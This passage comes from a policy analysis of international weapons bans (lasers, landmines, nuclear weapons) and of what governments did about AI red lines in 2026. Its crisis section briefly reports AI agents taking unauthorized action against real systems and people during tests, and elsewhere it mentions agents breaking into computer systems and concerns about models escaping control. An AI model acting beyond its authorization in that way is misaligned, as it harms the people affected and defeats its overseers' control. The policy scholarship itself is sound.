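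With those exceptions, the ban required states to give up very little. A blinding laser offered few advantages over a rifle, and commanders did not want their own soldiers blinded. The United States dropped its opposition and cancelled a portable laser weapon in the weeks around the final negotiations. Humanitarian concern started the campaign, but these military considerations made the ban easy to accept. China, Russia and the United States all eventually joined.

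In *Blinding Laser Weapons (Rule 86)* (2012), Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck treat the ban as customary law that grew directly out of the protocol's negotiation, so it would bind states that never joined the protocol. If they are right, the rule had formed within ten years. Some of the most important evidence comes from states that had been developing the weapon, which Henckaerts counts as specially affected. Still, the evidence is thinner than for gas. Armies have had little reason to use blinding lasers, so their restraint does not clearly show that they feel legally bound.

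In a paper on autonomous weapons, the ICRC (2026) cites the laser ban as one of the most effective humanitarian disarmament efforts, because states acted before the weapon was in wide use. But governments had also banned gas early, in 1899, and that ban collapsed within sixteen years. Acting early made agreement easier in both cases. The gas ban failed when gas, unlike lasers, offered generals a possible way out of a stalemate.

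### Landmines

An anti-personnel mine explodes when somebody steps on it, sometimes decades after a war. In 1996, governments working through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons tightened the rules on mines but could not agree on a total ban, because any country can block a decision there. Canada then invited the governments that wanted a ban to write their own treaty. They worked closely with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a network of charities that shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize.

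Negotiators finished the Mine Ban Treaty in less than a year. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) reports that 122 countries signed it in 1997, though China, Russia and the United States stayed out. President Bill Clinton had supported a ban early on, but the United States wanted to keep its mines on the Korean peninsula, and the other negotiators refused to make an exception.

Members of the Mine Ban Treaty may not make, use, store or transfer anti-personnel mines, even if an enemy uses them. They joined mainly for humanitarian reasons, and many of them gave up little military capability by doing so. They have since destroyed more than 55 million mines.

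The treaty banning anti-personnel mines has not created a customary ban. In *Landmines (Rules 81–83)* (2012), Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck found only a duty to take particular care when laying landmines, including anti-personnel mines if a state has not banned them completely. This implies that some states may still lawfully use them. Most governments had joined the treaty by then, but the largest military powers had not.

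The treaty still seems to have influenced the United States. In *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, Abramson (2026) writes that the country produced no new anti-personnel mines, used them only in one incident in Afghanistan in 2002, and sent none abroad until it supplied Ukraine in 2024. It also paid for more mine clearance than any other country. But a state can easily abandon limits it has no legal duty to keep, and in December 2025 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, rescinded the previous limits and allowed commanders to use some types of mine anywhere in the world.

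Members then began to leave the treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, according to MAG, a mine-clearance charity. Finland followed in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five are on or near the border of Russia, which never joined the treaty and has laid mines extensively in Ukraine. The Brussels Times' *Estonia and Lithuania withdraw from landmine treaty* reports that Lithuania's foreign minister called Russia the greatest long-term threat to Europe and said his country needed every available means of defence. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again. An analysis on ReliefWeb argues that the withdrawals show determination more than they strengthen defence, and that the mines could do more harm to these countries' own citizens than to an invader.

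Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because the treaty does not let a state withdraw during an armed conflict. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension either. Investigators have since found that Ukraine is using mines.

The treaty had 166 members before the five withdrawals and now has 162, including Lebanon, which has since joined, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The same report lists new mine use by Russia, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran as well as Ukraine. Mines and unexploded munitions killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, and Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the toll partly to new use and production. The withdrawals can hardly have affected that figure, since the first took effect four days before the year ended. Many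 of the casualties were in Syria, where people were returning to areas mined during the civil war.

The withdrawals also show why it matters whether a ban is part of customary law. A state that left the Chemical Weapons Convention would still have no right to use gas, because custom forbids it, but the five countries that left the Mine Ban Treaty then had to follow only the weaker rules on how to lay mines.

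### Nuclear weapons

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Fear of retaliation does not fully explain this, because for several years only the United States had the bomb, and it later fought wars against countries that had none. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald studied American decisions in Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf War of 1991 and found that moral and political inhibitions had also restrained officials. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" on atomic weapons. They evidently felt constrained by it even though they did not share it. By 1991, American leaders hardly considered using the bomb.

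Some scholars doubt that the inhibition is so strong. The political scientist T. V. Paul calls non-use a tradition rather than a taboo, and argues that leaders keep it largely to protect their country's reputation. *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), a survey study by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, found that a majority of Americans would approve of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city to save the lives of American troops. This suggests that the public might not enforce a taboo in wartime, though it does not show what a president would decide.

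A taboo or tradition against using a weapon is not a legal duty. In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Some governments argued that almost fifty years without their use showed that states felt legally bound not to use them. Nuclear powers and some of their allies replied that they had never given up the right to use the weapons, and that the circumstances in which they might do so had fortunately not arisen.

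In its advisory opinion of July 1996, the International Court of Justice found by eleven votes to three that neither treaties nor custom banned nuclear weapons comprehensively. It declined to apply the old treaties on poison and gas to them, noting that states had usually outlawed weapons of mass destruction through specific agreements. The General Assembly had repeatedly declared nuclear weapons illegal, but many states had voted against those resolutions or abstained. The judges saw signs that a legal conviction against nuclear weapons was beginning to form, but "the still strong adherence to the practice of deterrence" stood in its way.

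Deterrence makes it especially hard for a ban to become customary law. A state that deters its enemies has to say publicly that it would use its weapons in some circumstances, and mean it, so it constantly asserts that using them could be lawful. When Syria lied about its gas attacks, it implicitly acknowledged the rule against them. Nuclear powers have not used their weapons in war since 1945, but they officially deny that any rule forbids it.

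The judges split seven to seven on the most important question, and the president's casting vote decided it. The court held that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the laws of war, but that it could not tell whether this would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. Three of the seven dissenters voted against this because they considered nuclear weapons unlawful in all circumstances. The ICRC left the subject out of its study because the court had just dealt with it.

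Countries without nuclear weapons later tried the method that had worked for landmines. In 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in January 2021. It now has 75 members, and another 25 have signed but not ratified it, according to *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます* (Kawasaki, 2026). Its supporters stress the humanitarian consequences of nuclear war. None of the nine states with nuclear weapons has joined. In 2018 the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France jointly declared that the treaty would not bind them and rejected any claim that it contributes to customary law.

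The members held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. In their declaration, they attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", as *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports. They also agreed to set up a system to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) notes that they did not settle how to pay for it in the long term. Meanwhile, nuclear-armed states have been spending more on their arsenals, according to Yusupov's *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026).

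### When the main possessors stay out

Supporters of a ban often have to choose between a strong treaty that the weapon's main possessors won't join and a weak one that they will. The great powers joined the laser protocol because it required little of them, but stayed out of the mine treaty, which required much more. Governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons may soon face the same choice, since American and Russian opposition prevented a UN conference from agreeing to negotiate one in November 2026, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports.

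How much a treaty achieves when it binds only the states that join depends on how much of the harm those states cause. Many ordinary armies used landmines, so each country that joined the mine treaty and destroyed its stocks made some people safer, even without Russia. The nuclear ban treaty has not removed any warheads, because they all belong to states outside it. It can still stop its members from hosting nuclear weapons or helping others build them, and it can make the weapons less respectable. Its supporters hope this will eventually change opinion in the nuclear states. That may happen, but the mine treaty had a similar effect on American policy, and much of that effect was later reversed by one memo.

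A treaty that binds only the states that join it gives the least reassurance to the members that need it most. A member that borders a well-armed non-member gives up a weapon and gets no promise from its neighbor in return. Finland and Poland joined the landmine ban on those terms when Russia seemed less dangerous, and left when it became a threat.

An AI red line on something that many governments can do, such as social scoring, could start with the governments willing to join and reduce harm immediately. If the red line instead forbade training a system that only a few companies in the United States and China could build, and both countries stayed out, the treaty would be much more like the one on nuclear weapons. Members might still have more influence over AI than they have over warheads, because advanced AI depends on chips and the machines that make them, and the most advanced of those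 machines come from the Netherlands. Members that controlled part of the supply chain could make a forbidden system slower and more expensive to build, even in a country that refused to join and so was not legally bound by the ban.

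## Conditions under which a ban forms and lasts

A ban needs enough support to form, and it then has to survive wars, new technology and changes of government, as the withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty showed. Political scientists and lawyers have studied what helps bans form and last.

### How a norm spreads

A norm is a shared standard of proper behaviour. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes three stages in its spread. Campaigners first persuade some governments to adopt the norm. Once enough have done so, others follow quickly, often without pressure at home, because their leaders want to look legitimate, fit in and think well of themselves. Eventually people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

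Norms rarely reach a tipping point, where adoption changes from slow to fast, before about a third of states have adopted them. Campaigners for women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to persuade twenty states, roughly a third of those that then existed, and about 48 more followed in the next twenty years. Finnemore and Sikkink admitted that nobody had explained why norms tip or how to predict when they will.

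It also matters which states adopt the norm, because some are critical, meaning that the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. More than a third of the world's states have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear power has. Adoption by a third of states may be enough to prompt a rush of signatures but not to bind the critical states.

The content of a norm may also help it spread. Finnemore and Sikkink thought that norms against physical harm to vulnerable people spread easily between cultures, especially when the act leads directly to the injury. This might explain why the campaign against slavery succeeded while a temperance campaign, run by many of the people who campaigned against slavery and for women's suffrage, did not. Richard Price, who studied the taboo on poison gas, disagreed. He argued that gas is no more terrible than other weapons, so its nature alone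 cannot explain the ban.

### Which weapons states will give up

Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, examined how a weapon's characteristics affect whether a ban on it forms and lasts. These characteristics include its effectiveness, novelty, public reputation, extent of deployment and effect on the balance of power, and whether army doctors can treat the wounds it causes. Effectiveness probably matters most. Incendiary weapons cause severe burns, but they reach soldiers in fortified positions as few other weapons can, and states have agreed only to limit their use. States readily banned weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect. Such fragments make wounds harder to treat but add little military value.

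Attempts to limit new weapons have had mixed results. Governments banned blinding lasers before anyone had deployed them, but resisted early limits on submarines and nuclear weapons. Watts conceded that politics, culture and even the personalities of negotiators may matter more than any trait of a weapon.

According to Scharre and Lamberth's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), states want to limit a weapon when it seems horrible relative to its military value, and they can make the limit work when it is clear, armies are able to comply, others can check that they do, and few countries have to agree. Complete bans have generally done better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Early in the twentieth century, for example, governments tried to restrict how submarines and bombers chose their targets, but in wartime both sides eventually attacked targets the rules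 protected.

Scharre and Lamberth found that an agreement's legal status had little or no bearing on its success. The United States and the Soviet Union had no formal agreement on neutron bombs, yet both refrained from pursuing them. But they counted any restraint as success, so a truce that happened to hold scored as well as a law. A legal duty also gives other states grounds to act when a state breaks it.

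### Why inspections are hard to accept

Rivals seldom agree not to build a weapon, even though both would save money. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret, but inspections could in principle remove that fear. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspections are themselves dangerous, because inspectors who can confirm that a base holds no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it.

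They model one state that might arm and another that watches it. If the watcher relies on its own spies and satellites, a deal can hold when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watcher detects an attempt. S is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or war, G is what a cheating state gains from being armed rather than caught and punished, k is the cost of arming, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the most the cheating state can expect to lose when its arming is detected, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Better detection raises the left side and makes a deal easier.

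Inspectors raise τ, but they must not reveal so much that the watcher would do better to attack or arm than to keep the deal. Monitoring therefore has a minimum and a maximum level, and no deal is possible if the minimum exceeds the maximum. If inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

Coe and Vaynman tested this on three periods. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq needed access to the security office that had hidden Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes, but that office also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not armies or aircraft. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have shown how empty its military stores were.

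The third period, the Cold War, shows that better methods can sometimes solve the problem. In the early 1980s American negotiators proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then decided they could not accept such inspections themselves. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used narrower inspections instead. Some of these relied on a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones.

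The arms races in these periods account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Fear of inspection may not have caused all of it, since governments had other reasons to refuse limits. Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that meaningful agreements are impossible because China and Russia do not want the stability that the United States wants. The American and Soviet governments also had conflicting goals, but they still made several agreements. A state does not need to trust its rival's intentions if it can detect a breach in time to respond.

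### Six tests for a proposed ban

Together with the historical cases, these studies suggest six tests:

1. One sentence is enough to state the line, so that an official or engineer can tell what it forbids.
2. Other states can see a breach, without learning so much that the inspected state is in danger.
3. Complying costs a state little compared with what it would suffer from others' breaches. This is harder to satisfy when a technology also has civilian uses, which states do not want to limit, as Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point out.
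4. People can support the ban on several independent grounds, so it does not depend on one religion, ideology or balance of power.
5. The ban attaches to an existing duty, as the ban on gas built on older rules against poison. Campaigners may have to make the connection themselves. Opponents of "female circumcision" won more support once they called it mutilation and treated it as violence against women.
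6. The specially affected states do not steadily object.

The table applies these tests to each ban as it stood when governments made the main agreement. For piracy, it relies on long practice instead. Many of the answers are matters of judgement.

| Prohibition | Clear | Visible | Cheap to keep | Several grounds | Existing duty | No steady objection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piracy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Binds all |
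| Privateering, 1856 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Practice ended, though the United States never joined |
| Slave trade, 1815 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Binds all, after decades of coercion |
| Genocide, 1948 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Binds all |
| Torture, 1984 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Binds all, often broken |
| Apartheid, 1973 | Yes | Yes | Yes, for most | Yes | Yes | No | Binds all |
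| Gas shells, 1899 | Partly | Yes | At first | Yes | Yes | Partly | Collapsed in war |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ban on use binds all |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ban on use binds all; Soviet Union secretly built them |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ban on use binds all, according to the Red Cross |
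| Landmines, 1997 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Binds members only |
| Nuclear weapons, 2017 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No | Binds members only |
| Human cloning for reproduction, 2005 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No treaty |

The tests on cost and objection separate the bans on landmines and nuclear weapons fairly well from most of the bans that bind all states. The two tests are closely related, since a government usually objects to a ban because complying would be expensive, so adding up the tests a proposal passes would count some of the same evidence twice. The clarity test hardly distinguishes the cases, because nearly every ban passes it. The best evidence that clarity matters comes from the failed rules on submarines and bombing.

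The visibility of violations seems to affect whether states obey a ban more than whether it becomes law. The bans on torture and biological weapons became universal even though governments could hide violations, but some governments then broke them for years.

The table's six tests fit the ban on the slave trade worst. The ban fails three of them, yet it came to bind all states because Britain paid and coerced other states to accept it, and none of the tests accounts for a powerful state doing that. The ban on apartheid also became binding despite a government's objection, but one isolated government is a much smaller obstacle than several powerful ones.

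The proposed cloning ban failed in the opposite way. It passes four of the six tests, but a dispute over embryo research still prevented a treaty.

The answers can also change. Giving up gas became a greater military disadvantage in the trenches, as did giving up landmines for states bordering Russia. A ban that passes this test in peacetime should be tested again under the conditions in which states would be most tempted to break it.

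### Whether a disaster has to come first

Analysts at Chatham House, a British research institute, think meaningful global coordination on AI will become feasible only after a crisis that crosses borders. Schwab and colleagues summarize their reasons: companies hold the data on what their models can do, rivalry prevents binding commitments, and international institutions cannot enforce rules. Even after a crisis, the analysts expect coordination only where there are institutions to build on.

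Schwab and colleagues also discuss Hodes, who expects "convergence through practice", in which voluntary commitments gradually become shared standards that markets treat almost like regulation. That could happen without a disaster, but governments would still have to turn the standards into legal duties.

Disasters helped bring about some earlier bans. The Holocaust led to the Genocide Convention, and gas attacks in the First World War led to the Geneva Protocol. Finnemore and Sikkink note that wars and depressions can discredit old ideas and lead governments to look for new ones. Campaigners against the slave trade and landmines had no single disaster to cite, but they could point to many victims.

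No disaster came before the ban on blinding lasers, which makes it a clear counterexample to the view that bans require one. It suggests that foresight can be enough when people can easily imagine the injury and states give up little by accepting the ban. It offers less hope for banning something that governments or companies badly want.

A disaster doesn't guarantee a ban. The bombing of Hiroshima showed how horrible nuclear weapons were, but also how powerful, and other governments wanted their own. An AI disaster might also make governments want the technology if it looked like the successful use of a weapon. A disaster in which a system escaped its developers' control would probably make a better case for a ban, because rivals would have less reason to want such a system.

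Smaller incidents have not been enough to produce a ban so far. In July 2026, two leading developers and the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, described AI agents that had taken unauthorized action against real systems and people during tests. The institute counted nineteen such events across ten test runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. No binding international ban had followed by early December, though five months is little time for a treaty.

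If a crisis creates an opening for a ban, a drafted text and a working inspectorate will be more useful to governments than a general statement of concern. Preparing both beforehand makes sense even if nothing will pass until after a disaster. Waiting for a disaster is much harder to defend when the first one might be irreversible.

### Few cases and forgotten bans

Thirteen bans are a small sample, and they are not independent. The bans on gas and biological weapons share a history, and the same UN bodies helped to develop the bans on genocide, torture and apartheid. Hindsight also makes the sample less reliable, because it is easy to conclude after the fact that governments gave up little by accepting a ban, or to find an existing duty behind a rule that succeeded.

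A forecast is better evidence. Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, applied his list of traits to weapons that choose their own targets and concluded that states were unlikely to agree on a specific rule soon. Ten years later, they had still not agreed even to negotiate one at the UN. The forecast was right, but agreements to limit weapons are so rare that a forecast of failure is usually right.

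The most serious gap is the proposed bans that almost everybody has forgotten. In 1907 governments renewed a ban on dropping explosives from balloons and similar craft, but Watts reports that France, Germany, Japan and Russia did not ratify it. The ban is technically still in force but has not noticeably restrained bombing. Other proposals never became treaties, and historians have had little reason to study them. If many of those were also clear, widely supported and required little sacrifice from states, then passing the six tests is much weaker evidence of a new proposal's chances than the table suggests.

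## What states have said and done about AI prohibitions

An AI red line would be customary law only if states generally followed it and accepted that the law required them to. By December 2026, most evidence of practice came from national laws and guidelines. Evidence of acceptance came mainly from speeches and declarations made that autumn, after AI agents had broken into real computer systems.

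### National prohibitions

The most detailed survey of practice, by Schwab and colleagues, covers twenty jurisdictions without a leading developer. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026 they searched official gazettes, statute databases and ministry guidance, and did not accept summaries or news reports as evidence. They recorded laws, bills and non-binding guidelines, and noted when a full search found no rule of a given kind. They left out defence, national security and court rulings.

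One count lists 127 prohibitions: 90 on uses of AI, 24 on capabilities and 13 on outcomes. About half of the prohibitions on uses are in binding law, compared with a fifth of those on capabilities. Nineteen of the 24 capability prohibitions come from the United Arab Emirates, Australia and India, whose rules mostly say "should", so a developer could usually ignore them without breaking the law.

Only one prohibition concerns help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive cyber capability. No prohibition specifies a capability level that triggers it. Governments have adopted the most prohibitions in areas such as manipulation and child safety, where criminal law or online safety law already gave them a way to act. They have adopted the fewest to prevent catastrophes, where their common interest is clearest.

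Several jurisdictions address loss of control over AI. The United Arab Emirates' ethics guidelines state that AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people. The Australian state of New South Wales asks its agencies about limits on self-replication and ways to switch a system off immediately. India's guidelines require human approval for critical actions, and the EU's code of practice specifies when developers should not proceed. No two of these rules share a threshold or a trigger, so they have even less in common than the conflicting limits on bays that the International Court of Justice considered in 1951.

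More than half of the 127 prohibitions, including 27 of the 39 absolute ones, do not specify how anyone would detect a breach. Tests could help, but only six of the 136 provisions on testing and verification are in binding law, and only two of those six apply to the company that built the model. Tests of how much a system adds to what a person could already do appear only twice. Without such tests, a government can hardly know whether a model complies with a ban on helping people make weapons.

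The survey has limits as evidence of custom. The researchers chose jurisdictions partly for regional spread and partly for the languages they could read, so the percentages do not represent the world as a whole. They also recorded what the rules require, not what people do. A rule's formal legal status can understate its effect. For example, a Japanese expert told them that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Some of the missing prohibitions may exist in unpublished defence rules, but secret rules do not count towards custom.

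A bigger difficulty is that a national ban rarely shows what a government thinks international law requires. A parliament may ban AI-generated images of child abuse because voters demand it, without believing it owes other states such a ban. Where no company in a jurisdiction could build a forbidden system, the absence of such systems is not deliberate restraint.

### The Call for Control

Government statements are better evidence of what states accept as law. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's main debate in September 2026 mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. But a government can mention AI without accepting any rule about it.

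As the debate began, the leaders of Norway and Finland and a group of other governments issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The version that the President of Finland published on 21 September names the president of the European Commission and leaders or foreign ministers from twenty states, including Germany, Canada, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Kazakhstan and Türkiye. The United States, China, Britain and France are not among the twenty.

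The sentence "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control" comes close to a rule, but it does not identify anything that a state or company must not do. The next sentence says that people must develop and use AI in line with international law. This is useful because it treats existing law as applying to AI, but it does not say that existing law contains any AI-specific ban.

The leaders then asked companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Under this proposal, crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting of states, whereas a red line on the capability would make crossing it a violation.

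### The Security Council meeting

France used its presidency of the UN Security Council to call a meeting on 23 September. According to the Center on International Cooperation, it was the first the Council had devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI. The meeting was a briefing, so members made statements and did not negotiate a resolution.

Shang and Tan (2026) report in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, an article for the Chinese state news agency, that the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged states to write common rules within the UN. Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that humans must keep control of AI but said that each state should decide on the controls for itself. In the record, governments often endorse human control as a principle but decline, in the same speech, to let other governments define it.

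The Council also heard from people who do not represent states. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called for licensing of the most advanced systems, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. Amodei's proposed ban was one of the most specific put to the Council, but it would count towards customary international law only if a government adopted it.

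### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Government of the Netherlands has published. The governments were Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Google, Meta and all the Chinese developers were absent.

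The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating models, to sharing information about incidents and to protecting whistleblowers. They also commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognized, which would require very little of a developer in a country with weak standards.

Companies have made some of the firmest promises. They commit to disclosing their models' capabilities and known risks, and to being able to shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use. These safeguards are worthwhile, but a developer that adopts all of them may still build any system it likes. The text treats weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control as risks to mitigate, as a risk threshold does.

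The French presidency published the same text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, whether a document is a treaty depends on whether states meant to create obligations under international law, not on its name. Little here suggests that they did. Companies signed alongside governments, although the convention covers only agreements between states. The signatories merely saw value in exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" governments work together on serious incidents.

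### The Manchester Compact

Three weeks later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, used language much closer to that of a red line. He said nations must "draw a line in the sand" and accept that humans must always retain control over AI systems. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants to use it to agree on a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

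- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and developers keep it away from bad actors.

The four guardrails describe desirable outcomes rather than forbidden acts. Burnham warned that AI systems able to build their successors without human control would be a "dangerous tipping point", but the guardrails do not forbid building them. An official trying to enforce the first guardrail would need to know which failures count as violations, since every AI system sometimes does something its users did not want.

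The compact is only a proposal. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, and those standards could allow inspectors to test guardrails. The G20 has an advantage over the groups behind the Call for Control and the Paris Declaration because both the United States and China belong to it.

Neither these three texts nor the official statements reported from the Council meeting claim that international law already forbids a particular AI system or practice. They are soft law or proposals for it. The closest they come to a shared prohibition is the idea that humans must not lose control of AI, but no government has yet defined this precisely enough to show that another government has violated it.

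### The United States

The American government, whose practice would strongly influence any rule on advanced AI, has publicly opposed international control of the technology. President Donald Trump rejected "globalist" control of AI in his General Assembly speech on 22 September (Datoc, 2026, *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*). The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause the development of AI "or to constrain it with new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Kratsios had made a similar objection there a year earlier. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* reports that he told the UN it would not dictate American policy. In November 2026 Trump told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of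 robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

Within the United States, the government has relied largely on voluntary promises, such as the self-policing accord that AI executives signed after a White House meeting. In October Trump also announced the Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force led by the director of national intelligence. Creating the task force suggests that the government takes the security risks seriously, but it does not establish any prohibitions.

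### China

Chinese officials have been more supportive of international rules, at least in general terms. During his visit to Washington in September, President Xi Jinping said AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. At the Security Council, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for cooperation and for equal attention to development and safety. China has also promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in 2025.

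These statements commit China to very little. Supporting oversight through the UN also carries little risk for a government that has a veto in the Security Council and expects the United States to block anything ambitious. The support may still be sincere, because Xi's government has its own reasons to fear a technology that escapes the state's control. But the support would be much better evidence that China accepts prohibitions if Chinese officials named a system that Chinese companies must not build.

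### The talks between them

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before the September summit (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, China Daily, 2026). Trump and Xi then agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Wu, 2026).

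The United States and China used different names for their dialogue on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which were otherwise worded almost identically. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese State Council called it an "AI Dialogue". This is a small example of an incompletely theorized agreement, because each government could accept the same arrangement without adopting the other's vocabulary.

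On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that a US-China dialogue on AI had been launched. Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the November talks were still to come. Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. Neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after a warning.

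Neither government gave up an AI system or use by agreeing to the incident channel, so the channel is not a prohibition. It could still help a rule form, because each government would learn of conduct it could then react to. If China warned the United States that a Chinese model had escaped, and the United States replied that China had a duty to prevent such escapes, the reply would be evidence that the United States believed the duty was a legal one. If the exchange stayed secret, though, it could at most contribute to a customary rule between the two countries.

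### Persistent objection or silence

The United States has objected early and publicly, in two successive years, but mainly to global institutions and to limits on AI development. To be a persistent objector, a state has to reject a particular rule. Kratsios's objection would count for quite a lot against a proposed ban on building superintelligence or automating AI research, but much less against a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, because a government can accept that ban and still reject a world AI authority. So the United States is best described as a likely objector to some AI red lines and not yet an objector to the rest.

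More importantly, the United States is a specially affected state, so its opposition may be enough to stop a rule from forming at all. It would then not need to meet the strict conditions for persistent objection.

China is not a persistent objector, but its silence on particular bans does not amount to acceptance either. Its diplomats can call for human control in general without saying whether they would accept, for instance, a ban on systems that can copy themselves. Other governments could find out where both powers stand by proposing a precise text and asking them to respond.

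### What company pledges can do

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said at the Security Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can keep them aligned, monitored and safe. If every leading developer followed this standard, there would be real restraint, but by companies rather than states, so it would not count as state practice. The promises that developers made in Paris are not state practice either.

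Governments can turn such promises into law. The EU's AI Act already requires providers of the most capable models to test them and report serious incidents. Providers can sign a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to comply, but the duties apply whether or not they sign.

Pledges also help develop the methods a ban would need. METR and Apollo Research, which test advanced models before release, work largely under voluntary arrangements with developers. METR now helps the EU's AI Office assess the risk of losing control of AI, as Schwab and colleagues report. Evaluators complain that companies give them uneven access and only days to work. A government could fix that by requiring access in law, and it would start with tests that evaluators had already tried.

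A pledge may also make a ban politically easier, because developers that already comply have less reason to lobby against it. But a pledge can make a ban harder to achieve if officials treat it as a substitute. An expert in Canada told Schwab and colleagues that the country's voluntary code for AI developers had little influence because the major developers had not signed it.

### Whether a norm is forming

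The strongest case that a norm is forming is that many different governments now say humans must keep control of AI. Twenty-four states from Europe, Asia, Africa, North America, the Middle East and the Pacific have joined the Call for Control, the Paris Declaration or both. Xi has said the same, and so has a Russian diplomat who opposed an international regulator. Some governments reject the proposed institutions, but none in this record has claimed a right to build AI that nobody can control. The bans on genocide and torture also began with broad statements like these.

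The pace of change also supports this case. The number of speeches on AI rose from five to 128 in four years, which is fast by diplomatic standards. Law can form quickly when the states most involved do not object, as the rules on outer space did.

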